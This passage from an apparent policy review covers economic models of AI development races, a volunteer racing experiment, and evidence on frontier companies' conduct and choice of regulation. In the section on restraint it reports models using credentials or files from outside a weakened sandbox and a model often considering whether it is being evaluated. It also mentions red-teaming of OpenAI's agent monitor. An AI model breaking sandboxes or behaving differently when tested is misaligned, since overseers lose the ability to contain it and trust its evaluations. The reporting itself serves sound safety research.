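| Below 50% | None, because releasing now also gives the highest joint profit |
| 50% to 60% | Both release too early |
| 60% to 73% | One or neither releases early, although both releasing would give a higher joint profit |
| Above 73% | None, because both wait, as they would if they coordinated |

Whether a problem arises within a range depends on how good the tests are and how similar the flaws are. The table also leaves out releases caused only by fear of missing out, which would make premature release more common.

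The percentages are so high because a catastrophe is assumed to cost the company no more than a safe product earns. If it cost 99 times as much, waiting could be worthwhile for the companies once the chance of danger reached 1%, rather than 50%. The table also covers only profits. Choi and colleagues show that if a catastrophe would do enough damage to the public, society is best off when neither company releases early. Too little early release is then a problem only for the companies, so premature release is the problem that matters for regulation.

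Choi and colleagues recommend making companies pay for more of the damage they cause, though not necessarily all of it. For example, if customers gain three times as much from a safe product as the company earns, the company receives only a quarter of the total benefit, so the right penalty is a quarter of the damage. That penalty would give a single company the right incentives. Two companies might still release early to take market share from each other, so they also recommend weakening the first-mover advantage.

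Choi and colleagues' model depends heavily on companies being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. A company might be able to do this with a faulty driverless car, another application they mention, but not with an AI system that has escaped human control. Their model also assumes that releasing a product immediately reveals whether it is safe, whereas in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model a period without accidents can be weak evidence of safety.

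### More companies, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of companies affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. When more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

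When there are enough companies, they race even though winning has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hurt companies whether or not they raced, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner but has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 200. The winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20, so each company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out can expect −80, so it does better by racing, since it might win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

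The same critical number of companies determines whether giving each company more resources makes AGI safer. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, they can also make it safer if there are few companies, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. In a crowded market, they make it more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only two or three companies were in the race.

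In the model, a race is less harmful when there are fewer companies, and when companies credibly commit to going slower, because their rivals then slow down too. In some cases, a cautious public project that competes with the private ones also helps. But having fewer companies would also give each one more power, which antitrust authorities usually try to prevent.

The model fits AI companies least well in its sharp division between speed and safety. Some of the work that makes an AI system safer, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, also makes it easier to sell, so companies would be less tempted to cut that work than the model implies. A regulator also cannot tell whether there are too many companies just by counting them, because the critical number presumably depends on the value of winning and the risk of disaster, which nobody knows.

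### A scenario of 18 or 69 months

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much faster three competing companies would develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which assumes an 18-month period of rapid progress and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The results therefore describe that scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

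Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But safety knowledge grows with time, so going faster leaves less of it to protect each new model. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

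Companies go too fast for two reasons. Each wants to beat the others to the prize. Each company also bears only a third of the losses its own research may cause, because the other two bear the rest.

Gan asks how much an extra month must reduce the hazard before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the three companies together would accept a month that reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to justify waiting. A company that counts only a third of the losses needs three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. The contest raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points, so a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it removes about 8.3 points of hazard.

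| What makes companies hurry | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much the contest contributes to the difference between the full race and the common rule depends on which cause we remove first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. Removing it after the shared hazard cuts the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the difference. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the average would be 44%, and the shared hazard would matter more than the contest.

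The common rule would nearly stop capability research for years. If it could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Gan's calculation also omits the public's gains from better AI and losses from a catastrophe, so 69 months is the best pace for the companies but not necessarily for society.

Audits without speed limits do not slow the race in this model, because each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. Gan applies this to the White House Accord. If its audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by raising the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The fall of 21 percentage points from audits alone would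 still be a very large benefit, so the result supports adding speed limits to audits rather than doing without audits.

The contest plays a large role partly because of how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capabilities and worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so, rather than measuring how much a head start is worth. No strength of contest gives that result if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.

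When the dangerous period is very short, each month is so dangerous that a company reduces its risk by getting through it quickly, which cancels much of the benefit of going slower. When the chance of catastrophe is low, companies would spend more than half their computing power on capabilities even without a contest. Companies still race in both cases, but Gan's explanation no longer applies. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The researchers were not asked to assume development at full speed, and estimates that assumed it should be higher. Still, for anyone who finds the survey estimates plausible, the finding that the contest is the main cause deserves little weight.

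### Signs of a harmful race

In the *Racing to Ruin* example where customers may switch supplier, the three zones can be separated by the level of hazard. Below 0.3, both companies gain by continuing, as in the innovation zone. Between 0.3 and 0.8, they continue only to take customers from each other or to avoid losing them, so the race is harmful. Above 0.8, both would stop voluntarily, as in the safe-by-default zone, but only if they could see each other stop and trusted each other to do so. Otherwise the harmful-race zone has no upper limit. Harm to the public would lower the 0.3 border, for the same reason it shrinks the innovation zone in Han and colleagues' model.

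A regulator can't observe the hazard directly, but could measure or at least ask about several other things that matter in these models:

| What to look at | Points towards a harmful race | Points away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the first good product | Most stay when a rival catches up | They switch easily |
| Extra profit from a better model | Comes mostly from rivals' customers | Comes mostly from new uses |
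| News that a company has slowed down | Reaches rivals late, or never for internal models | Reaches rivals quickly |
| Companies' expectations of each other | They think rivals would never stop | They think rivals would stop if they did |
| Companies sharing the same chips and staff | Many | Few |
| Flaws in rival models, if tests are good | Mostly the same | Mostly different |
| Cost of a disaster | Falls mostly on the public | Falls mostly on the companies |

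Some of these figures are fairly easy to get. Companies' sales records show how many customers leave when a rival releases a better model, and a regulator could run the same tests on several models to see whether they fail in the same places. It is much harder to find out what companies really expect of each other, because each has a reason to say that it would stop if the others did.

These signs show only what drives the race, so a regulator would still need some idea of the danger. If the danger is close to zero, companies fighting over each other's customers are engaged in ordinary competition, which benefits the public.

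The models also disagree about some of the policies that might help:

| Model | More competition | Monitoring and commitments | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Pushes the race further, but with a limit if companies see each other stop | Faster news usually helps, but can backfire when trust is low | Knowing about rivals' internal models makes pacing easier |
| Choi and colleagues | Can make release too early or too late | Better tests before release can make premature release more or less likely | Freely available models weaken the first-mover advantage |
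| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Moves resources from safety to speed | A credible promise to go slower makes rivals slow down | – |
| Gan | Makes each company race harder | Audits reduce risk but not speed, and one company's restraint achieves little | Publishing every finding at once removes the reason to race |

The effect of competition depends largely on whether each new company adds its own computing power and hazard. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that companies share a fixed pool of resources, which seems realistic while chips are scarce. In Gan's model, each new company has its own computing power. Gan's main results also assume that the total hazard at any given pace stays the same however many companies there are. If each new company added its own hazard instead, individual companies might slow down as their number grew, but the total risk would still rise in all the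 cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

The models also disagree about how much one company can achieve by slowing down first. In Gan's scenario, if one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan's companies each choose one level of research for the whole period, so they can't promise to slow down if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other as the race goes on, so restraint by one can lead to restraint by both.

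This also explains why the models disagree about very dangerous races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard can make companies stop, because each company can end the danger by stopping first and its rivals will follow. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a crowded market, one company dropping out changes little, so the others carry on even when the winner ends up worse off than if nobody had raced. Great danger can therefore stop a race only if the companies recognise it and believe that their own restraint will change what their rivals do.

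Openness looks most attractive in Gan's model, but only if every company publishes its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would advance everyone's models. A delay of even a few months would restore part of the head start. Choi and colleagues make a more modest case for openly released models as cheap alternatives to the leaders' products. But if many companies built on the same open model, they would share its flaws, and in Choi and colleagues' model shared flaws can make premature release more likely. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to speed up, and counts only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger of criminals using the findings.

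## What experiments and company conduct show about the present race

Economic models can show how competition might make AI companies careless, but not whether it does. Evidence on whether it does comes from an experiment in which volunteers pretended to run rival companies, and from the conduct of real companies. Much of what outsiders know about that conduct concerns Anthropic, because it let an evaluator see a good deal of its internal data.

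### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Participants raced in pairs in a version of Han and colleagues' game. Unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and it earned more each round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

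A winner could still lose everything to a setback. As in the original model, the probability rose in proportion to the player's unsafe rounds, here to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules give these expected points per player:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices people made, from round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
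| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction.

The 10% group was added later, and its members chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the level of risk may not explain the difference.

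People may have treated maximum risks of 60% and 90% alike because an occasional unsafe move was unlikely to cause a setback in either case. Against a rival who was always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum was 90%.

### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had. A rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.8 to 2.4, depending on what else the analysis took into account. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65–70%.

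The effect was weaker in the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, the odds rose by about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger effect may therefore come from differences between pairs.

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, overstates the evidence. In one version of the analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, but only when both players had just chosen safely. After other combinations of moves, the same analysis implies that falling behind made little difference or was associated with slightly safer play. When the researchers left out first-round choices, the 34% effect was no longer statistically significant.

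Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. The players' choices also couldn't cause a disaster for the public. People might take more care if strangers could get hurt, or less if strangers would suffer most of the harm. Companies have far more than £2 at stake, and they have boards, lawyers and reputations to consider. The players saw each other's moves after every round, whereas an AI company rarely knows how carefully its rivals test. The experiment gives some reason to look for copying among companies, but it is weak evidence about how much they copy each other.

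### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports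 that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

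If these gains build on each other, being first will be worth more, and every company will have a stronger reason to hurry.

A race can be fast without being harmful, as development in the innovation zone is, so it matters more whether safety work keeps up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does give the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power, and includes a promise to let outside evaluators monitor them.

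Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid giving away information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and they may also keep the whole race from speeding up. Because the public can't see the redacted evidence, it has to trust METR's judgment.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one indicator in the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. The difference between the two versions mattered because a factor of two was part of the company's threshold for AI-accelerated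 research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In reviewing the company's February report, METR had also accepted that the risk was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey.

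In both cases the company presented its evidence as more reassuring than it was. A company under pressure to release models has a reason to do that, but any company writing about its own safety does too, and we can't tell from two reports which reason was the cause. Anthropic also allowed the criticism to be published. It had the right to veto publication of a third review, on the risk of misaligned behaviour, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

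### Time for testing

Testing periods seem to have shortened as competition increased. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true for known problems, but it is less convincing for dangers that nobody has written a test for.

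Outside tests of Anthropic's models have also been brief. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR ran it on 38 difficult software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR had access for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company that autumn, which was a large improvement, but it was there to study the pace of research, and Anthropic did not hold any release for the result.

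METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found some, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards against severe harm. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the decision. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in 2026, so two of the leading developers now make part of their caution depend on what other developers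 do.

A company in the safe-by-default zone would have little use for such a clause, since it would want to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did. The clause might be only a precaution, but it shows that OpenAI could imagine competition making its safeguards too burdensome.

AI companies change their plans in response to rivals' launches. In December 2025, weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put off other projects and improve ChatGPT. The company released its next model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks. This shows that OpenAI could rearrange its priorities very quickly when a competitor caught up, but not that it cut its safety tests short.

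### Calls to slow down

Some people in the race say they would prefer a slower one. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. The employees' statement asking for tools to pace AI development followed in July. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Leaders of other large AI companies then joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

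Anthropic kept developing AI. METR was still at the company when Amodei published the essay, and its estimate of a doubled pace covers the period up to October. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up.

Anthropic's views on China make a slowdown harder to arrange. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Amodei's position is consistent, since a joint slowdown could preserve the lead. But countries can't all agree to slow down if each will do so only while it stays ahead.

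### Evidence of restraint

Companies have sometimes given up sales for safety. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the developer can't take it back. In 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software flaws, to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. OpenAI also paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach.

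Keeping a model from customers may not slow the race, because the developer can still use it to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included recent internal models. Withholding Mythos Preview reduced the danger from criminals but probably did little about the danger from the research itself.

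Some safety results have improved quickly. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A company that neglected safety would probably not have achieved this. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

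Customers may also reward careful developers. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's growth is compatible with the strategy and shows that a company can spend heavily on safety and still grow. But customers may be paying for models that write good code. They can see whether a model does their work reliably, and have much less reason to care whether its developer could control a more powerful one.

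### What only the companies know

Several figures would help to settle which zone the frontier race is in, and companies hold nearly all of them:

| Missing data | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Computing power and staff used for safety and for capabilities, over several years | Whether safety work is keeping up |
| Safety staff's requests for delays, and managers' answers | Whether rivals' launches cut testing short |
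| Tests and incidents involving models that only employees use | How dangerous development is before release |
| Customers lost when a rival releases first | How much a head start is worth |
| Internal forecasts of what rivals would do | Whether companies expect others to slow down if they do |

METR has seen some data of this kind at Anthropic, including evidence on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks that it could not publish. Its estimate provides little evidence about Google, Meta, xAI or developers in China. Relying so heavily on one company could mislead in either direction. Anthropic may be more careful than the others, but its faults are also easier to find because it let METR examine its data.

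### Which zone fits best

This evidence counts fairly strongly against frontier development being in the safe-by-default zone. Leaders and employees say the pace should be slower, yet it has increased at the company that METR measured. Competition seems to leave developers room to take care over faults that customers notice or that would immediately embarrass them, but less room to slow down.

The innovation zone is harder to rule out, because the companies' conduct doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The best evidence against it is that people who profit from fast AI development are asking for it to slow down. But they may be wrong about the danger, or may hope for rules that burden smaller rivals. The harmful-race zone seems the most likely of the three, but only moderately so. Someone who started out thinking an AI disaster was extremely unlikely could accept all of this evidence and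 still conclude that the race does more good than harm.

Many narrow applications probably belong in other zones. A hospital can test two X-ray-reading programs on the same old scans and buy the one that makes fewer mistakes, so a careless developer may lose sales before it hurts many patients. That could put such programs in the safe-by-default zone, although they already need regulatory approval, and nobody can be sure how careful their developers would be without it. Software that writes advertisements is a better candidate for the innovation zone, since most of its mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. But a narrow application can still endanger outsiders. An AI tool that only designs viruses could do far more damage than its developer could pay for, and its customers might never notice anything wrong with it.

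## Choosing a rule when the odds are unknown

Even someone who thinks the frontier race is probably harmful can't reliably estimate that probability. Several methods for choosing a rule don't require an estimate, and they can lead to different rules from the same facts.

In an invented example, a legislature can pass no rule, a strict rule that requires every developer to take full precautions, or a provisional rule that starts mild and tightens if signs of danger appear. The table gives society's welfare in each zone, where 0 means that people are as well off as they would be without the technology.

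| Rule | Safe-by-default zone | Harmful-race zone | Innovation zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −100 | 100 |
| Strict | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Provisional | 49 | 10 | 85 |

The strict rule prevents the damage from a harmful race but gives up half the benefit of the technology in the innovation zone. The provisional rule gives up 15% of the benefit there, but it tightens only after a harmful race has done some damage. The small differences in the safe-by-default zone come from paperwork.

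### The worst case and the largest regret

The most cautious method is to compare the rules by their worst results. These are −100 with no rule, 48 with the strict rule and 10 with the provisional one, so the strict rule is the best by this measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo used this kind of method to derive their hard limit on developers.

Choosing a rule only by its worst case ignores all its other possible outcomes. If having no rule in the innovation zone were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the strict rule would still be chosen. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, concludes that this method is often too conservative.

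Another method accounts for missed gains by measuring regret, the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded in the same circumstances. In the harmful-race zone, for example, the best policy yields 50 and the provisional rule yields 10, so the provisional rule's regret is 40.

| Rule | Safe-by-default zone | Harmful-race zone | Innovation zone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
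| None | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Provisional | 1 | 40 | 15 | 40 |

The provisional rule has the smallest maximum regret. It is never very far from the best rule, although it isn't the best in any zone.

Climate researchers use this method too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by regret ("how much better could we have done?") if a policy rests on the wrong model. The study still averages over uncertain numbers within each model, and uses regret only for the choice between models, where there is no consensus on the odds. Lawmakers could do the same with AI, using averages for what they can estimate, such as the cost of an audit, and regret only for the question of which zone they are in.

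The case for the provisional rule depends on how quickly it works. Suppose the regulator notices the danger too late, so the rule yields −20 in a harmful race instead of 10. Its largest regret then rises to 70, and the strict rule, whose largest regret is 50, becomes the better choice. The same is true whenever the provisional rule yields less than 0 in a harmful race. A legislature that will not review its rule for three years should therefore be careful about assuming that the provisional rule would yield 10.

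Minimising regret also has the odd feature that a bad proposal can change the choice between two good ones. Suppose someone proposes a state monopoly on AI development, which would yield 20 in the safe-by-default zone, 75 in a harmful race and 0 in the innovation zone. Its largest regret is 100, so it isn't a serious contender. But it raises the best possible result in a harmful race from 50 to 75, which raises the provisional rule's regret there from 40 to 65. The strict rule's largest regret is still 50, so the strict rule now wins. It is hard to see why a proposal nobody should adopt ought to decide between the other two, so lawmakers shouldn't put much weight on a result that changes when they drop such a proposal from the list.

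### How precise do the odds need to be?

Lawmakers who are willing to use rough odds can compare expected values, the average results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that only the harmful-race and innovation zones are possible. (The safe-by-default zone makes little difference, because the three rules are within 2 points of each other there.) If the chance of a harmful race is q, the expected values are

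No rule: 100 − 200q

Strict rule: 50

Provisional rule: 85 − 75q

Having no rule is best if q is below 12%, the provisional rule from 12% to 47%, and the strict rule above 47%.

Experts therefore don't have to agree on the probability of a harmful race to agree on a rule. One who puts it at 15% and one who puts it at 45% should both support the provisional rule, while experts at 5% and 60% would favor different rules. If the provisional rule takes effect too late and yields −20 in a harmful race, it is best only between about 16% and 33%, so fewer people would agree on it.

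If the only choice is between no rule and the strict rule, there is a simple formula for the break-even point. Let O be the cost of over-regulation, which is what the strict rule gives up in the innovation zone. Let U be the cost of under-regulation, which is what having no rule loses in a harmful race. The expected loss is q × U without a rule and (1 − q) × O with the strict rule. These are equal when

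q = O / (O + U).

In the example, the loss from over-regulation (O) is 50 and the loss from under-regulation (U) is 150, so the strict rule is better when the chance of a harmful race is above 25%. If U were 4,950, the break-even point would be 1%. If O were 450 and U were 150, it would be 75%.

Two people can therefore agree about the odds and still disagree about the rule. If both think there is a 10% chance that the race is harmful, the one who expects a recoverable accident should oppose the strict rule, and the one who expects a catastrophe should support it. To use the formula, a legislature needs to know roughly how much harm would come from wrongly adopting the strict rule or wrongly rejecting it, and only whether the odds are above or below the break-even point. Past regulatory mistakes give a rough idea of how large such harms can be.

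### When waiting is worth it

Option value is the extra value a decision has because it keeps other choices open. Waiting has option value only if people will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

In the example, if the chance of a harmful race is 25%, having no rule and having the strict rule are each worth 50 on average. If lawmakers could learn the zone before choosing, they would pick the strict rule a quarter of the time and no rule otherwise, for an average of 87.5. Knowing the zone would therefore be worth up to 37.5. The provisional rule is worth about 66, so it captures a little under half of that gain.

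Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, because "waiting" can mean delaying the technology or delaying the rule. Which kind of waiting keeps choices open depends on what people can undo. If lawmakers can repeal a mistaken strict rule after a year and recover most of the lost benefit, the loss from over-regulation falls from 50 to 10. If they can instead stop a harmful race after a year with little damage, the loss from under-regulation falls from 150 to 30.

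| What lawmakers can undo | Cost of over-regulation | Cost of under-regulation | Chance of a harmful race that justifies the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| An unnecessary rule | 10 | 150 | 6% |
| A harmful race | 50 | 30 | 63% |

People who fear that an AI system could escape human control think lawmakers could repeal an unnecessary rule but could not undo the harm from failing to regulate. Others point out that states rarely repeal occupational licensing rules, and they think an unnecessary AI rule would last too.

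Each side is right about some cases. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released. But a patient's death while a treatment is held up is also permanent, and if a rule drives researchers out of a field, repealing it may not bring them back. A legislature can make its own mistakes easier to undo, for example by giving a rule an expiry date. It has much less control over whether an AI disaster is reversible.

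The other condition, that waiting brings information, may not hold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the uncertainty about advanced AI may not resolve before governments have to make consequential decisions. If lawmakers will know no more next year than they do now, waiting only postpones the same choice. Anyone who proposes to wait, whether by pausing AI or by leaving it alone, should be able to say what they expect to learn and how.

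### Learning from time, from use and from tests

Economists have reached quite different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI because they make different assumptions about how people learn that it is harmful.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model industries that can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't go back. In the model, people learn about the risk simply as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that there won't be one.

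In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence in its safety grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

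A better technology should spread more slowly where the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that when most of the benefit lies in the future, a short delay loses relatively little of it. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

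The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend partly on the starting point. In the model, the new technology begins no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. By the model's formula, no industry should adopt it for about 18 years in the slower case and about nine in the faster one. AI is already better than older methods at many tasks, so waiting means giving up benefits immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the right values.

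Without regulation, companies in the model adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be a disaster for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt AI. A temporary ban in the most dangerous industries would change this order, while a single tax on AI would only slow everyone down.

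Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that delay can fail if people discover a harm only by using the technology. Suppose that a new AI tool has a 35% chance of being harmful. It brings a gain of 10 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 20 a year if it is harmful, so on average using it loses 0.5 in the first year. If people use it everywhere, any harm is certain to show within a year. If they use it in half of all places, there is a 50% chance that the harm will show. In the second year they use it everywhere if that looks worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but Gans's model gives the following totals for the two years:

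| In the first year, people | Total if they can stop using the tool | Total if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Use it in half of all places | 2.75 | 1 |
| Use it everywhere | 6 | −1 |
| Wait for laboratory tests with a 50% chance of finding any harm | 3 | 3 |

If people can stop using the tool later, they should introduce it everywhere at once, even though they expect to lose a little in the first year, because they will then know whether to keep it. If they can't stop, a limited introduction is better than a full one, and laboratory tests are better than either. Waiting without tests has no benefit, because people learn nothing during the year.

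Gans thinks that laboratory tests suit products such as drugs, but may miss harms that depend on how large numbers of people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour for the worse once everyone uses it. Gans also points out that finding a harm is of little use if there is nothing to switch to, and suggests public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, which would keep open the option of switching.

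The argument for rapid adoption assumes that people will survive the first year. The argument is reasonable for harms such as misinformation or lost jobs, which are the ones Gans mainly has in mind, but rapid adoption would be a terrible way to find out whether an AI system can escape human control. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* more cautiously proposes running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

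### Why a tax on harm may not be enough

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens when a developer and a regulator disagree about the danger. Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the damage. In their model, such a tax works perfectly if everyone has the same beliefs and the developer can afford to pay it.

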